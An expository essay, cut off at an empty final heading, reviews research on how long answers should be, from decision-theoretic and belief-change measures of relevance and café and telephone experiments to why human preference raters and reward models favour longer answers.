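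Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, sets out van Rooij's measure and then disputes it. Let $a^*$ be the action the asker would take with no further information, and let $EU(a, A)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ once the asker has learned $A$. The value of $A$ is

$$UV(A) = \max_a EU(a, A) - EU(a^*, A),$$

which is how much better the asker can do by changing plans. Benz's example is an oil company that intends to build a platform off Alaska and could build off Brazil instead. News that Brazil has more oil is valuable. News that confirms the choice of Alaska has a value of zero, because the company would have built there anyway.

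Benz thinks this is the wrong way to choose an answer, though it is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay for a survey. Suppose a visitor asks where to buy an Italian newspaper, and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the station sells them and a 1/3 chance that a place called the Palace does. In fact, both do. The visitor was already going to try the station, so "at the station" has a value of zero. "At the Palace" has a value of 1/3 if the two chances are independent, because it raises the visitor's chance of getting a newspaper from 2/3 to 1. But both answers get the visitor a newspaper, and neither seems better.

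Benz argues that the problem arises because the formula uses the wrong person's beliefs. It measures how far an answer changes the asker's expectations, but an answerer who knows the facts should consider how likely the asker is to succeed after hearing it. By that measure, "at the station", "at the Palace" and a complete list of shops are equally useful. This seems right to me as an account of helpful answering, though Benz has to appeal separately to Grice's maxim of Manner to prefer the shorter answers to the list.

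So usefulness also needs a cost term, but a much smaller one than informativeness does. A speaker can always add another informative fact about the world. But once the visitor knows one place that sells the newspaper, naming another doesn't raise the chance of success, so even a tiny cost is enough to end the answer.

The right length for an answer still depends on the purpose of the question. According to Benz, someone who asks where coral reefs grow out of curiosity expects a full answer. Someone who asks a stranger where to buy a ticket for the next train to Potsdam would be happy to hear of one nearby shop, and even happier if the stranger gave them a ticket.

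### Inferring the decision problem from the question

The barista has to guess the customer's decision problem from the question. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) model this guess with PRIOR-PQ in *Relevant answers to polar questions* (polar questions are yes-or-no questions). Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, give the equations, which describe three people.

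- The *base respondent* answers the literal question truthfully with "yes" or "no".
- The *questioner* has a decision problem, made up of the possible states of the world, the available options, the utility of each option in each state, and beliefs about which state is actual. The questioner tends to ask whichever question would most improve the decision, expecting a plain answer from the base respondent.
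- The *pragmatic respondent* hears the question and works back to the decision problems that would have made somebody ask it.

Bayes' rule gives this last step. If $Q(q \mid D)$ is the probability that a questioner with decision problem $D$ asks question $q$, then

$$P(D \mid q) \;\propto\; Q(q \mid D)\,P(D).$$

A customer who wanted wine would probably have asked for wine, so a question about iced tea makes that problem unlikely. The respondent then chooses a reply $r$ by softmax, with the utility

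$$\mathbb{E}_{D \mid q}\Big[(1-\beta)\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_Q^{\,r} \,\|\, \pi_R)\big) \;+\; \beta\,V(D^{\,r}) \;-\; C(r)\Big].$$

The KL term measures how far the questioner's beliefs after the reply, $\pi_Q^{\,r}$, differ from the respondent's beliefs, $\pi_R$. A reply has *epistemic relevance* to the extent that it reduces this difference. $V(D^{\,r})$ is the questioner's expected utility from the decision after hearing the reply, and it measures *action relevance*. $C(r)$ is the cost of the reply. The weight $\beta$, unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty, runs from 0 for a respondent who cares only about sharing information to 1 for one who cares only about the decision.

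People with different problems can ask the same question. *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* (Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins) describes a case where someone asks to borrow a blanket. You don't have one, but you have bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. If the blanket is for a sleepover, you should mention the sleeping bag. If it is for packing a large mirror, you should mention the bubble wrap, even though the pillow is more like a blanket.

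Some evidence suggests that people think this way. Tsvilodub and colleagues showed 50 people replies that said no and offered one alternative, and asked why each reply was reasonable. People cited what the questioner wanted in 43% of their explanations, features that mattered for that purpose in another 20%, and general similarity in only 21%. The researchers call this mild support, which seems fair for a small exploratory study.

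The best-fitting weight $\beta$ varied widely between studies. According to Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistic models, it was 0.96 for a study with questions like the one about iced tea, and 0.29 for a study with changing contexts like the blanket's. So action relevance got nearly all the weight in the first study, and information got most of it in the second. A separate fitting run for the blanket study gave different values again. PRIOR-PQ can describe people's answers after researchers have tuned it to them, but it doesn't provide a fixed rate for trading knowledge against usefulness.

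To estimate the utilities, the researchers asked 453 people how happy someone who wanted one thing would be to get another. On a scale up to 100, close substitutes such as iced coffee averaged about 57, items of the same general kind such as soda about 36, and unrelated items such as Chardonnay about 24. Ratings from the language model GPT-4o-mini correlated with people's at 0.92, so a survey may not always be necessary.

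Researchers usually write the list of possible replies by hand as well, which would not work for a chatbot that can say anything. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had language models propose the replies instead. The models did this well and gave good intuitive judgments of the alternatives, but they were worse at judging them by formal or theoretical measures.

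### How many drinks should the barista name?

A simplified version of the café example shows how the inference determines the length of the answer. The café has no iced tea, but it has iced coffee, soda and wine, and exactly one of these is what the customer needs. A reply scores 1 if it names that drink and 0 if it doesn't, minus 0.15 for the effort of naming each drink.

The barista uses the customer's question to infer how likely each drink is to meet the customer's need. Suppose the three needs are equally common, and that a customer asks for iced tea 30% of the time if iced coffee would meet the need, 15% if soda would, and 5% if wine would. Bayes' rule then gives iced coffee a 0.6 chance of meeting the need, soda 0.3 and wine 0.1. The barista names the drinks with the highest chances first.

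| Chances (coffee, soda, wine) | Name none | Coffee | Coffee and soda | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.69 | 0.55 |

In the top row, adding soda to the reply raises the chance of success by 0.3, which is more than the effort penalty of 0.15. Adding wine raises it by only 0.1 for the same penalty, so the barista should stop at two drinks. If the barista is nearly sure that the customer wants something like iced tea, as in the bottom row, the best reply names only the coffee. In both rows, the barista should name a drink if the chance that the customer needs it is greater than the penalty for mentioning it.

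The effort penalty of 0.15 per drink is arbitrary, but its exact value matters less when the barista understands the customer better. With chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, naming two drinks is best only if the penalty is between 0.10 and 0.30. With chances of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, naming one is best at any penalty from 0.04 to 0.95.

A barista might instead value only information about what is in stock. If the customer considers all eight combinations of the three drinks equally likely, each drink named halves the possibilities and raises the log probability of the truth by 0.69, so naming the wine is exactly as informative as naming the coffee. This barista does best to list all three drinks if the effort penalty is below 0.69 per drink and none if it is above, so naming the coffee alone is never the best reply.

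The example is much simpler than a real exchange. A real customer could ask what else there is, for instance, so an answer that omitted the right drink would rarely be useless. Even so, people in café experiments most often mention only the closest substitute.

### Measuring relevance as a change in belief

Decision-theoretic measures need a list of actions and a utility for each, but people can often judge relevance without either. If someone asks whether a wedding will be outside, "It already started to rain" seems more relevant than "It's cloudy", whatever the asker plans to do about it. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026) compares three main families of belief-change measures to find which measure best matches such judgments for yes-or-no questions.

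*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. Entropy reduction is the amount of uncertainty an answer removes. Warstadt and colleagues used the size of the change in either direction, since an answer that makes someone less sure can still be relevant.

Here, *KL divergence* measures how poorly the listener's beliefs before the answer approximate their beliefs after it.

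The *Bayes factor* is the number by which an answer multiplies the odds of "yes". If the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, the factor is 9. The researchers in effect scored each answer as 1 minus the smaller of the Bayes factor and its inverse, so the score is between 0 and 1 and does not depend on which side the answer favours.

The measures can disagree sharply, as these examples show. The examples use natural logarithms and leave out the rescaling that the study applied to entropy and KL divergence.

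| Probability of "yes", before → after | Entropy change | KL divergence | Bayes factor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 → 0.9 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 → 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 → 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 |

Entropy change assigns no relevance to an answer that turns a confident "no" into an equally confident "yes", because entropy is the same before and after. KL divergence assigns a low score to an answer that settles a question if the listener already expected that answer. The Bayes factor assigns the maximum score to any answer that removes all remaining doubt.

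In the main experiment, participants read short scenes, such as one in which a burglar asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house. They rated how likely "yes" was before and after the answer, how committed they were to each estimate, and how relevant the answer was. Across the 220 participants, the Bayes factor score predicted individual relevance ratings clearly better than any other single measure. Its lead mostly vanished when ratings were averaged for each item. The Bayes factor and entropy change then both correlated with relevance at 0.89, and KL divergence at 0.82. In a follow-up, other participants rated only relevance. The correlations fell to 0.77 for both the Bayes factor and entropy change, and to 0.71 for KL divergence, perhaps because nobody had prompted these participants to think about their beliefs.

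Changes in confidence also mattered. Suppose you have seen three apples from a barrel, two of them red, and then learn that exactly two-thirds of the whole barrel is red. You become more confident in your estimate, but the estimate itself stays the same, so all three measures give a score of zero. Adding a measure of the change in confidence improved the predictions of all three.

Like the question under discussion, these measures don't determine how long an answer should be. None of them subtracts the reader's effort, and a plain "No" to the customer who wanted iced tea already gets the highest possible Bayes factor score, so a longer answer can't score higher. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that askers have broader goals, and adapt an old example about bourbon. A customer with five dollars to spend asks whether a bottle of Jim Beam costs more than that. "Yes" fully answers the question,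 but "Yes, but a fifth of Wild Turkey is $4.99" also tells the customer about a bottle they can afford.

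## Experiments on how much people say and what readers make of excess

The bourbon question comes from a telephone study that the psychologist Herbert Clark published in 1979. A young woman rang shops, banks and restaurants in the San Francisco area, asked each a question and wrote down the reply. The people who answered didn't know they were taking part in research, whereas later experimenters have mostly used students and paid volunteers.

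### What shopkeepers told a caller

In Clark's experiment, a caller asked 30 merchants, "Do you close before seven tonight?" Twenty-five told her what time they closed, and only four gave just the yes or no that the question required.

The bourbon calls tested whether a stated purpose changes the reply. The caller asked 100 liquor merchants whether a fifth of Jim Beam (a fifth of a gallon) cost more than $5. It did almost everywhere, by 59 cents or a little more. Before asking, she told half of the merchants "I want to buy some bourbon" and the other half "I've got $5 to spend." A caller with five dollars presumably needs to know whether she can afford the bottle, so the "yes" itself matters to her. Leaving out a few unusable replies, 50% of the first group said yes, with or without the price, compared with 67% of the second.

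The caller's purpose affected whether merchants answered the literal question, but hardly changed how many volunteered the price (34 of 50 in the first group and 33 of 50 in the second). But the rise from 50% to 67% is only just significant, and only on a one-sided test.

Clark's credit-card calls give better evidence that people adjust the length of a reply to suit the asker. The caller asked each of 200 restaurants one of four questions. Diners in Palo Alto used five kinds of credit card at the time, and Clark reasoned that the wording of a question indicates how many the caller owns. If she has only a Master Charge card (now Mastercard), she will ask about it by name. If she has all five, she can ask "Do you accept credit cards?", since any of them will do. If she has three or so, she will probably ask "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" and hope to hear a list.

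The restaurateurs replied much as this reasoning predicts. When the caller named a card that the restaurant took, only 2 of 52 listed the others, though all 52 took others. Among those who took credit cards, just over half gave a list when she asked about "credit cards", and nine in ten did when she asked about "any kinds of credit cards". They needn't have been thinking about which cards the caller had, because a habit of answering questions about kinds by naming kinds would produce some of this pattern.

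The restaurateurs also seem to have considered what a bare "yes" would suggest. A caller who hears "yes" to either of the general questions will probably assume that the restaurant takes all the major cards. Every restaurateur who took just one card named it, while only 60% of those who took all five said which they accepted. Saving effort can't fully explain this difference, since most of that 60% said something like "all major credit cards", which is no longer than naming one card. Hawkins and colleagues later repeated the credit-card study with 25 participants. According to Linglib, two of the three wordings drew complete lists at similar rates and the third drew far fewer, as their model had predicted (75%, 66% and 12%).

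### The café experiments

*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea more tightly by fixing what the person answering could offer. The study recruited 162 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each person read four short scenes from a set of 30, like the one in which a customer asks for iced tea, and typed a reply. Every scene offered a close substitute, something of the same general kind and something unrelated. The scenes came in pairs, with iced coffee, for example, as the close substitute in one and the unrelated item in the other, so someone who simply liked mentioning iced coffee would have been wrong in one of the two.

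About 80% of replies went beyond "no". Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) reported that 52% of replies named only the close substitute, 18% named the item of the same general kind, with or without the substitute, and 10% listed everything. Almost nobody offered the unrelated item alone.

Iced coffee is both the most useful alternative to iced tea and the most similar one, so this result can't show whether people were going by usefulness or similarity. To separate the two, the researchers ran a second experiment with another 130 people, eleven of whom they excluded. They wrote 12 sets of options and put each set into two contexts. For example, a friend asks for a blanket either for a sleepover or to pack a mirror. Each participant saw a given set in only one context.

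The items people offered changed with the context, so people did track the purpose, though many hedged. A third of replies named only the option that best suited the purpose, while 10% named only the option most like the request, whatever the purpose. Another third offered some other related item or a mixture. Only 3% listed every option, down from 10% in the first experiment, where the scene revealed less about what the customer wanted. That fits the earlier café calculation, in which a barista who is surer of the customer's need names fewer drinks, but the two experiments used different scenes, so the drop may have other causes.

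These participants also had their own reason to be brief. They earned £0.60 for about four minutes' work, had to type every word, and couldn't paste text from the scene. The instructions told them to be helpful, though a real barista might not be. The effort of typing might explain why so few people listed everything, but it doesn't explain which item they chose, because "bubble wrap" takes about as much typing as "sleeping bag".

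### Language models in the same café

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same scenes to language models from early 2023, and looked most closely at a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called davinci-003. They prompted it with no example, with an example that explained the reasoning but left out the reply, with an example reply alone, and with both the reasoning and the reply. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer in the second experiment.

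| Answer offers | People | GPT-3, no example | Explanation only | Example reply only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most useful option | 33 | 6 | 28 | 54 | 45 |
| Only the option most like the request | 10 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Other related options or a mixture | 33 | 31 | 21 | 15 | 22 |
| An unrelated option | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Every option | 3 | 42 | 39 | 0 | 9 |
| No option | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
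| Something else | 13 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

When given no example, GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its answers and never gave a plain "no". Explaining why some options matter more than others barely reduced the listing, but giving one example reply eliminated it. The researchers had put the most useful option first in every list to make the task easier for the models, so a model that just repeated the first item would have scored well.

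Not every version of GPT-3 offered something every time. The earlier davinci-002 gave a plain "no" in up to half of its answers, depending on the prompt. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may list less than models because typing takes effort, and that a penalty on length might bring the models closer to human answers. Such a penalty would discourage a list of four items, but it wouldn't help the model choose between keeping the sleeping bag and keeping the bubble wrap.

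Two years later, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested newer models on the scenes from the first experiment. They measured how far each model's mix of answers was from people's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions match and grows as they differ. A model that gave all five kinds of answer equally often would score 0.154. The open model Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.28 with no example, 0.21 with an example that included the reasoning, and 0.15 with an example reply alone, so even its best score was about the same as that of an even spread of answers. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters scored 0.17 with no example, better than the large one, but 0.50 when the researchers gave it an explanation.

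OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini came much closer to people's answers when the researchers split the task into steps. In the fullest version, GPT-4o-mini proposed goals the customer might have, questions the customer might have asked and replies the barista could give. It also rated how well each item would suit each goal, and an ordinary program did the rest of the PRIOR-PQ calculation. This version matched people's answers about as well as the researchers' hand-specified model did, and better than a single prompt that set out the same reasoning in words.

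Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so neither set of numbers shows how today's chatbots would answer. The comparison does suggest that a model can have most of the knowledge needed for a well-judged reply and still not use it when asked directly.

A model also has to come up with plausible goals for the questioner. In a small side study, 35 people read the scenes without the list of options and named three goals the questioner might have. Of their responses, 42% were specific goals, such as getting the item for a friend, 35% were simply getting the item, and 17% were finding out what was available. GPT-4o-mini's suggestions were plausible but stayed closer to the requested item and less often involved other people. A chatbot with the same tendency could easily miss that a customer is ordering for someone else.

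### Writing for a known audience

Models do adjust when the prompt describes the reader. *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* adapts a 1987 experiment by Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark, and has models describe pictures of a city to readers who do or don't know it. Like people, the models wrote longer descriptions for readers who didn't know the city and used more proper nouns for those who did.

People also shorten their descriptions over a conversation as they develop shared ways of referring to things. The models' descriptions got shorter over several turns too, but this seemed to depend on whether the user's messages were getting shorter. The study therefore attributes the models' economy to patterns in their training data and reinforcement learning, not to a drive to save effort. This could be a problem in practice, because someone who types a long, careful question may want a one-line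 answer.

### Do listeners mind redundant descriptions?

The café experiments recorded what people offered but did not test whether the customers minded hearing more. *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) studied both speakers and listeners, using everyday objects such as apples, towels and boxes.

In their first experiment, ten students looked at pictures and told a partner how to move real objects to match. If there were two apples, the speaker had to say which one to move. If there was only one, "the apple" was enough, and "the apple on the towel" gave more information than the partner needed. Speakers added a description on 98% of trials with two apples, so they rarely said too little. They also added one on 30% of trials with a single apple, which Grice's disputed maxim forbids.

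Another 22 students then rated instructions from 1 to 5. When there were two apples, instructions that didn't specify which one to move averaged 2.8, against 4.35 for instructions that did. In a follow-up with one apple, the gap between concise and over-described instructions was much smaller, at 4.69 against 4.41 in one condition and 4.64 against 4.21 in the other. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that listeners judge over-descriptions to be no worse than concise ones.

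That conclusion seems too strong. The concise instructions received higher ratings in both conditions, and a study of this size could easily miss a small penalty. In the one fair comparison in the original version of the experiment, the concise instruction was rated significantly higher, 4.91 to 4.3. (The other comparison was unfair because "Put the apple on the towel" didn't say that the speaker meant the other towel.) The ratings fit better with the view that listeners mind too little information a great deal and too much only slightly.

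Redundant words can also slow listeners down without lowering the ratings they give. In a 1995 experiment that Engelhardt and colleagues describe, people heard "Put the apple on the towel in the box" while looking at one apple on a towel, an empty towel and a box. On 55% of trials they glanced at the empty towel, apparently taking it for the destination. When there were two apples and the extra phrase helped tell them apart, they did so on only 15% of trials. Engelhardt and colleagues tracked eye movements in their third experiment and also found signs of confusion after redundant descriptions. Some of the confusion comes from the grammar, though. In the 1995 experiment, people almost never looked at the empty towel when they heard "the apple that's on the towel", which is just as redundant but can't be misread.

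Other researchers dispute how tolerant listeners are of excess. Davies and Katsos (2010), in *Over informative children*, concluded from earlier work that adults rarely over-inform when there are few objects and the differences are obvious, and that they penalise others for doing it. Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, then reported that speakers and hearers are sensitive to both too much and too little information, and attributed the 2006 result to pragmatic factors. The original team replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that they had never claimed people were completely insensitive to either. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much listeners penalise excess.

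### When a redundant word helps

A word that looks redundant may still help the listener. *The lady doth protest too much!*, by Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues, cites a 2020 paper by Judith Degen and colleagues showing that speakers mention a colour more often when it is unexpected. They are more likely to say "yellow strawberry" than "yellow banana", even if the noun alone would identify the object. The paper by Pulapura and colleagues also cites findings that speakers use more of these extra words in cluttered scenes and when talking to learners.

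The rational speech act model can account for this if its listener sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a listener who hears "the strawberry" finds a yellow one 80% of the time, and adding "yellow" raises this to 98%. The log probability of success then rises by about 0.20. For a yellow banana, adding the colour might raise the success rate only from 97% to 98%, which increases the log probability by 0.01. If the model subtracts 0.05 for each word, as in the earlier example of the egg, the speaker should mention the colour of the strawberry and leave out the colour of the banana.

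So a description or a chatbot's answer can be longer than logic requires and still be the right length for its audience. If the cook might misread "six minutes, starting from boiling water" as six minutes from when the pan goes on the stove, a few more words about when to put the egg in could be worth reading, though they add nothing for a cook who understood the first time.

### Reasons nobody asked for

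Grice's shop assistant said that the shop was open and also listed the evidence, which made the caller wonder whether there was some doubt about it. Pulapura and colleagues tested a closely related inference, about somebody who defends a choice that didn't seem to need defending.

On a standard Bayesian account, each good reason makes the conclusion more probable or leaves it unchanged. Pulapura and colleagues add the speaker's effort. In their model, a speaker weighs the log probability that the listener will find an action justified against the effort of giving reasons. If the listener would already give a 95% chance that ordering a takeaway was justified, even perfect reasons could raise the log probability by only 0.05. If the listener would give it 30%, they could raise it by 1.2. If the effort counts for 0.5 on the same scale, the speaker would give reasons only in the second case.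 A listener who knows this and hears four reasons for ordering a takeaway can infer that the speaker expected an objection.

The researchers recruited 60 native English speakers on Prolific and showed them invented text-message conversations. In each, one character told a friend about something she had done, either with no explanation or with four good reasons. Some actions were trivial, such as ordering food, and others were important, such as moving to a new flat. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how favourably the speaker had expected her friend to view the action, and how favourably the friend would view it now.

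For trivial actions, giving reasons cut the odds of a higher rating on the first question by about half. Readers thought the speaker had been expecting disapproval. This effect disappeared for important actions. On the second question, giving reasons made the friend's predicted opinion of important actions more favourable, but made no detectable difference for trivial ones. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that for trivial actions, the reasons helped about as much as the suspicion of expected disapproval hurt.

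The first result is good evidence that saying too much can convey something the speaker didn't intend. The evidence that it makes people less persuasive is weaker, since giving reasons never left the friend with a lower opinion than giving none. The comparison between trivial and important actions is also confounded, because the friend had hinted at wanting an explanation only in the important cases. Readers may have been reacting to the missing invitation rather than to the triviality. And because the conversations contained either four reasons or none, the experiment can't show whether one or two would have worked better than either.

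These results make it more plausible that padding could lead a cook to doubt the six minutes. But the participants read a few lines by a particular person and then answered questions about what that person expected. People skimming a chatbot's answer may never ask themselves those questions. Pulapura and colleagues also point to evidence that people come to expect extra detail from speakers who are usually wordy, and they think listeners may not be suspicious of a talkative speaker's reasons at all. If that holds for chatbots, regular users would be less likely than new ones to doubt the six minutes because of the padding.

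## Preference data and why raters favour longer answers

Experiments have found that readers mind a missing detail a great deal and a redundant one only slightly. The people who label preference pairs probably react the same way, which would lead them to favour longer answers. Their labels do favour longer answers, but by less than the behaviour of reward models would suggest.

### How far the labels lean

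Singhal and colleagues measured the preference for longer answers in each dataset by checking how often the longer answer was labelled as preferred. If length were unrelated to the labels, this would happen half the time. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight answers to each prompt, and correlated the model's scores with answer length within each set of eight. Because they compared answers to the same prompt, the correlation can't come from some prompts needing longer answers than others.

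| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | StackExchange upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | The prompts that produced the answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Nobody compared the answers in RLCD, the dataset with the strongest lean towards longer answers. The answer the model wrote when told to be unhelpful was automatically labelled the worse one, and unhelpful answers apparently tend to be short. So raters' psychology can't directly explain the largest of these three figures, and it applies most clearly to the smallest.

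Newer figures are similar. In Anthropic's data from conversations with a chatbot, the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs and shorter in 40%, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

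The preference for longer answers can be much stronger in particular settings. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares human and model judgments in several languages, found the strongest human preference for length in Hindi. People judging which of two Hindi answers was more relevant picked the longer one 85.6% of the time. The answers may explain this result as much as the judges do, since the short ones may not have addressed the question.

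### Why a slight lean can produce a strong correlation

Labels that favour the longer answer only 55.7% of the time can produce a reward model whose scores correlate with length at 0.72, because a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how much each extra word adds to the score. If a reward model learned only that longer answers win slightly more often, and gave each answer a tiny bonus for every word, its scores would correlate perfectly with length, even though it predicted the labels little better than a coin toss. The correlation of 0.72 therefore suggests that the model learned little besides length.

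Singhal and colleagues looked at individual training pairs to see why. They trained each reward model for five passes over the data and recorded how much higher it scored the labelled winner of each pair than the loser. For most pairs this margin stayed close to zero, so the model had learned very little from them. They then grouped the pairs by margin and checked how often the longer answer had won in each group.

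The reward model's confidence was closely related to answer length. When the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, both when raters agreed with its choice and when they didn't. The pattern was clearest in WebGPT.

A rater might prefer an answer because it explains a step better or avoids a subtle mistake. The reward models in this study were built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which probably couldn't detect many of those differences, but any language model can detect length. The labels are also inconsistent, which makes subtle reasons harder to learn. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, and the judges agreed only 59% of the time.

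By a rough estimate, Zhao and colleagues' standard reward model exaggerated the human lean towards longer answers fairly modestly. It predicted the label correctly in 80% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 59% of pairs where the shorter one had. If pairs of equal length are left out, this means the model picked the longer answer about 64% of the time, compared with 59% for the human raters. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, had almost exactly the same two accuracies.

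### Extra words count most in short answers

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone, so its predictions show the average trend. For answers under 100 tokens, the predicted score rose almost in a straight line. Between 100 and 200 tokens, it rose more slowly and unevenly. Beyond 200 tokens, length barely helped predict the score.

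This is roughly what we would expect from raters who worry about missing information. A ten-word answer may well leave out something the reader needs, and the next ten words may supply it. By 200 tokens, the answer probably includes the most important points.

But the curve shows the reward model's ordinary scores, so it combines any bias with any real improvement from the extra words. The flat part could mean that raters stop caring about length, or that there were too few long answers to show a trend.

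Pragmatics suggests several reasons why human raters might lean towards longer answers. They make different predictions, and some are much better supported than others.

### A missing detail costs more than a spare one

Suppose a rater can't tell whether the cook needs the sentence about boiling eggs at high altitude. Without it, the cook might end up with a runny egg, but including it might waste a few seconds of the cook's time. A rater who minds the runny egg much more than the lost seconds will prefer the longer answer, even when the sentence is probably unnecessary.

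The ratings that Engelhardt and colleagues collected for instructions about apples and towels give a sense of scale. Leaving out a necessary description lowered an instruction's rating by 1.55 points on a five-point scale, and adding an unnecessary one lowered it by 0.28 or 0.43, depending on the condition. If $p$ is the chance that the detail is needed, a rater with these attitudes should prefer the longer version when

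$$1.55\,p > 0.28\,(1-p),$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 15%. With the larger penalty of 0.43, the threshold is about 22%. So the rater would often choose the longer answer while thinking that the extra detail was probably useless. These numbers come from single sentences about household objects, and the penalty for three spare paragraphs would surely be larger.

If raters prefer longer answers because they fear omissions, the preference should be strongest among very short answers, and Zhao and colleagues' curve fits that. Raters also shouldn't favour padding that contains no information, since complimenting the cook, for example, doesn't supply a missing instruction. Fear of omission can therefore explain a preference for fuller answers, but not for "Great question!" If such padding is favoured, someone or something else must be treating length as fullness, and the reward model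 is an obvious candidate.

### Judging on somebody else's behalf

A rater who sees only a cook's question about boiling an egg has to guess where the cook lives and whether they have boiled one before. Raters who apply an external rubric are likewise choosing for a reader they have never met. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the use of such rubrics as common practice and contrasts it with a dataset for which about 3,600 people in five countries followed their own opinions.

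The café example shows how this can change the labels. Suppose a rater has to choose between a reply that mentions only the coffee and one that mentions both the coffee and the soda. The table shows the scores for both replies, calculated as before with a penalty of 0.15 for each drink mentioned.

| What the customer needs | Chance | Coffee only | Coffee and soda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced coffee | 0.6 | **0.85** | 0.70 |
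| Soda | 0.3 | −0.15 | **0.70** |
| Wine | 0.1 | **−0.15** | −0.30 |
| Average | | 0.45 | **0.60** |

If customers did the labelling, 70% of them would choose the shorter reply, because the soda is no use to them. A rater who wants the best result on average would choose the longer reply every time. Both choices are reasonable, because the customers know what they need, while the rater is allowing for people who might need different things.

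A policy trained on the rater's labels would keep mentioning the soda to a customer who had said she can't stand fizzy drinks, unless the data also included cases where such information changed the rater's verdict.

Research on overhearers supports part of this account. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark confirmed in 1989 that people in a conversation understand what the speaker is referring to better than people who overhear it. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), in *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, cite the same study to link being able to respond to a speaker with understanding them. A rater is in much the same position as an overhearer. A cook who wonders about altitude can ask in the next message, but a rater who sees a single exchange can't, so a gap in the answer looks permanent.

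The analogy is limited because these studies tested how well people understood speech, not which written answers they preferred. If raters prefer longer answers because they are judging on behalf of others, people who asked the question themselves should have a weaker preference for length. No published study seems to have tested this by having askers and outsiders judge the same pairs of answers.

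The indirect evidence is mixed. The people who labelled Anthropic's data had typed the prompts themselves while chatting with the model, and the longer answer still won more often. But they were paid to make conversation, and few of them can have needed the answers themselves, so even they may have been imagining a reader. On StackExchange, many voters have arrived with a problem slightly different from the asker's, so an answer that covers several versions of the problem can collect votes from all of them.

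### Raters get no time back

Relevance theory counts the effort of reading against an answer. A cook who gets the short answer reads only six words. A conscientious rater reads both answers, 58 words in all, before choosing, so choosing the short one saves the rater no effort. To penalise padding, the rater would have to imagine the time somebody else would spend reading it.

A rater in a hurry can save effort by skipping some of the text. De Langis and colleagues studied this by blurring the text, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They paid 300 native English speakers $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers. A pair and its prompt averaged 356 words.

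The raters paused on only 55% of the words in the answers. Some of the rest were words like "the", which readers normally skip, but the skipped words clustered near the ends of answers. Raters skipped an average of about 22 words in the answers they rejected, compared with 16 in the answers they chose. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often make up their minds before they finish reading.

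If so, padding at the end of an answer barely burdens the rater, who may never read it, but it still makes the answer look substantial. Padding at the start is harder to avoid. Raters should therefore be more tolerant of a closing "Enjoy your egg!" than of an opening "Great question!", which would be easy to test by comparing the same sentence in both positions.

The study shows that raters skim, but not that skimming makes them favour longer answers. Pairs of raters who agreed with each other had paused on almost exactly the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed, so skimming didn't make the labels less consistent. It could still make them consistently shallow, since two raters who both judge by appearances will agree. Some raters also mark an answer down for the effort it takes to read. They were asked to give a reason for each choice, and "more concise" was one of the options.

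*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, also warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, relying instead on length, tone or formatting. It presents this as a possible source of bias and doesn't report measuring it.

A better test would give raters a reason to care about how long an answer takes to read. For example, they could use each answer to complete a timed task and then say which answer they preferred. If raters favour longer answers because they overlook the effort of reading them, that preference should be weaker in this test.

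### Taking words as a promise of content

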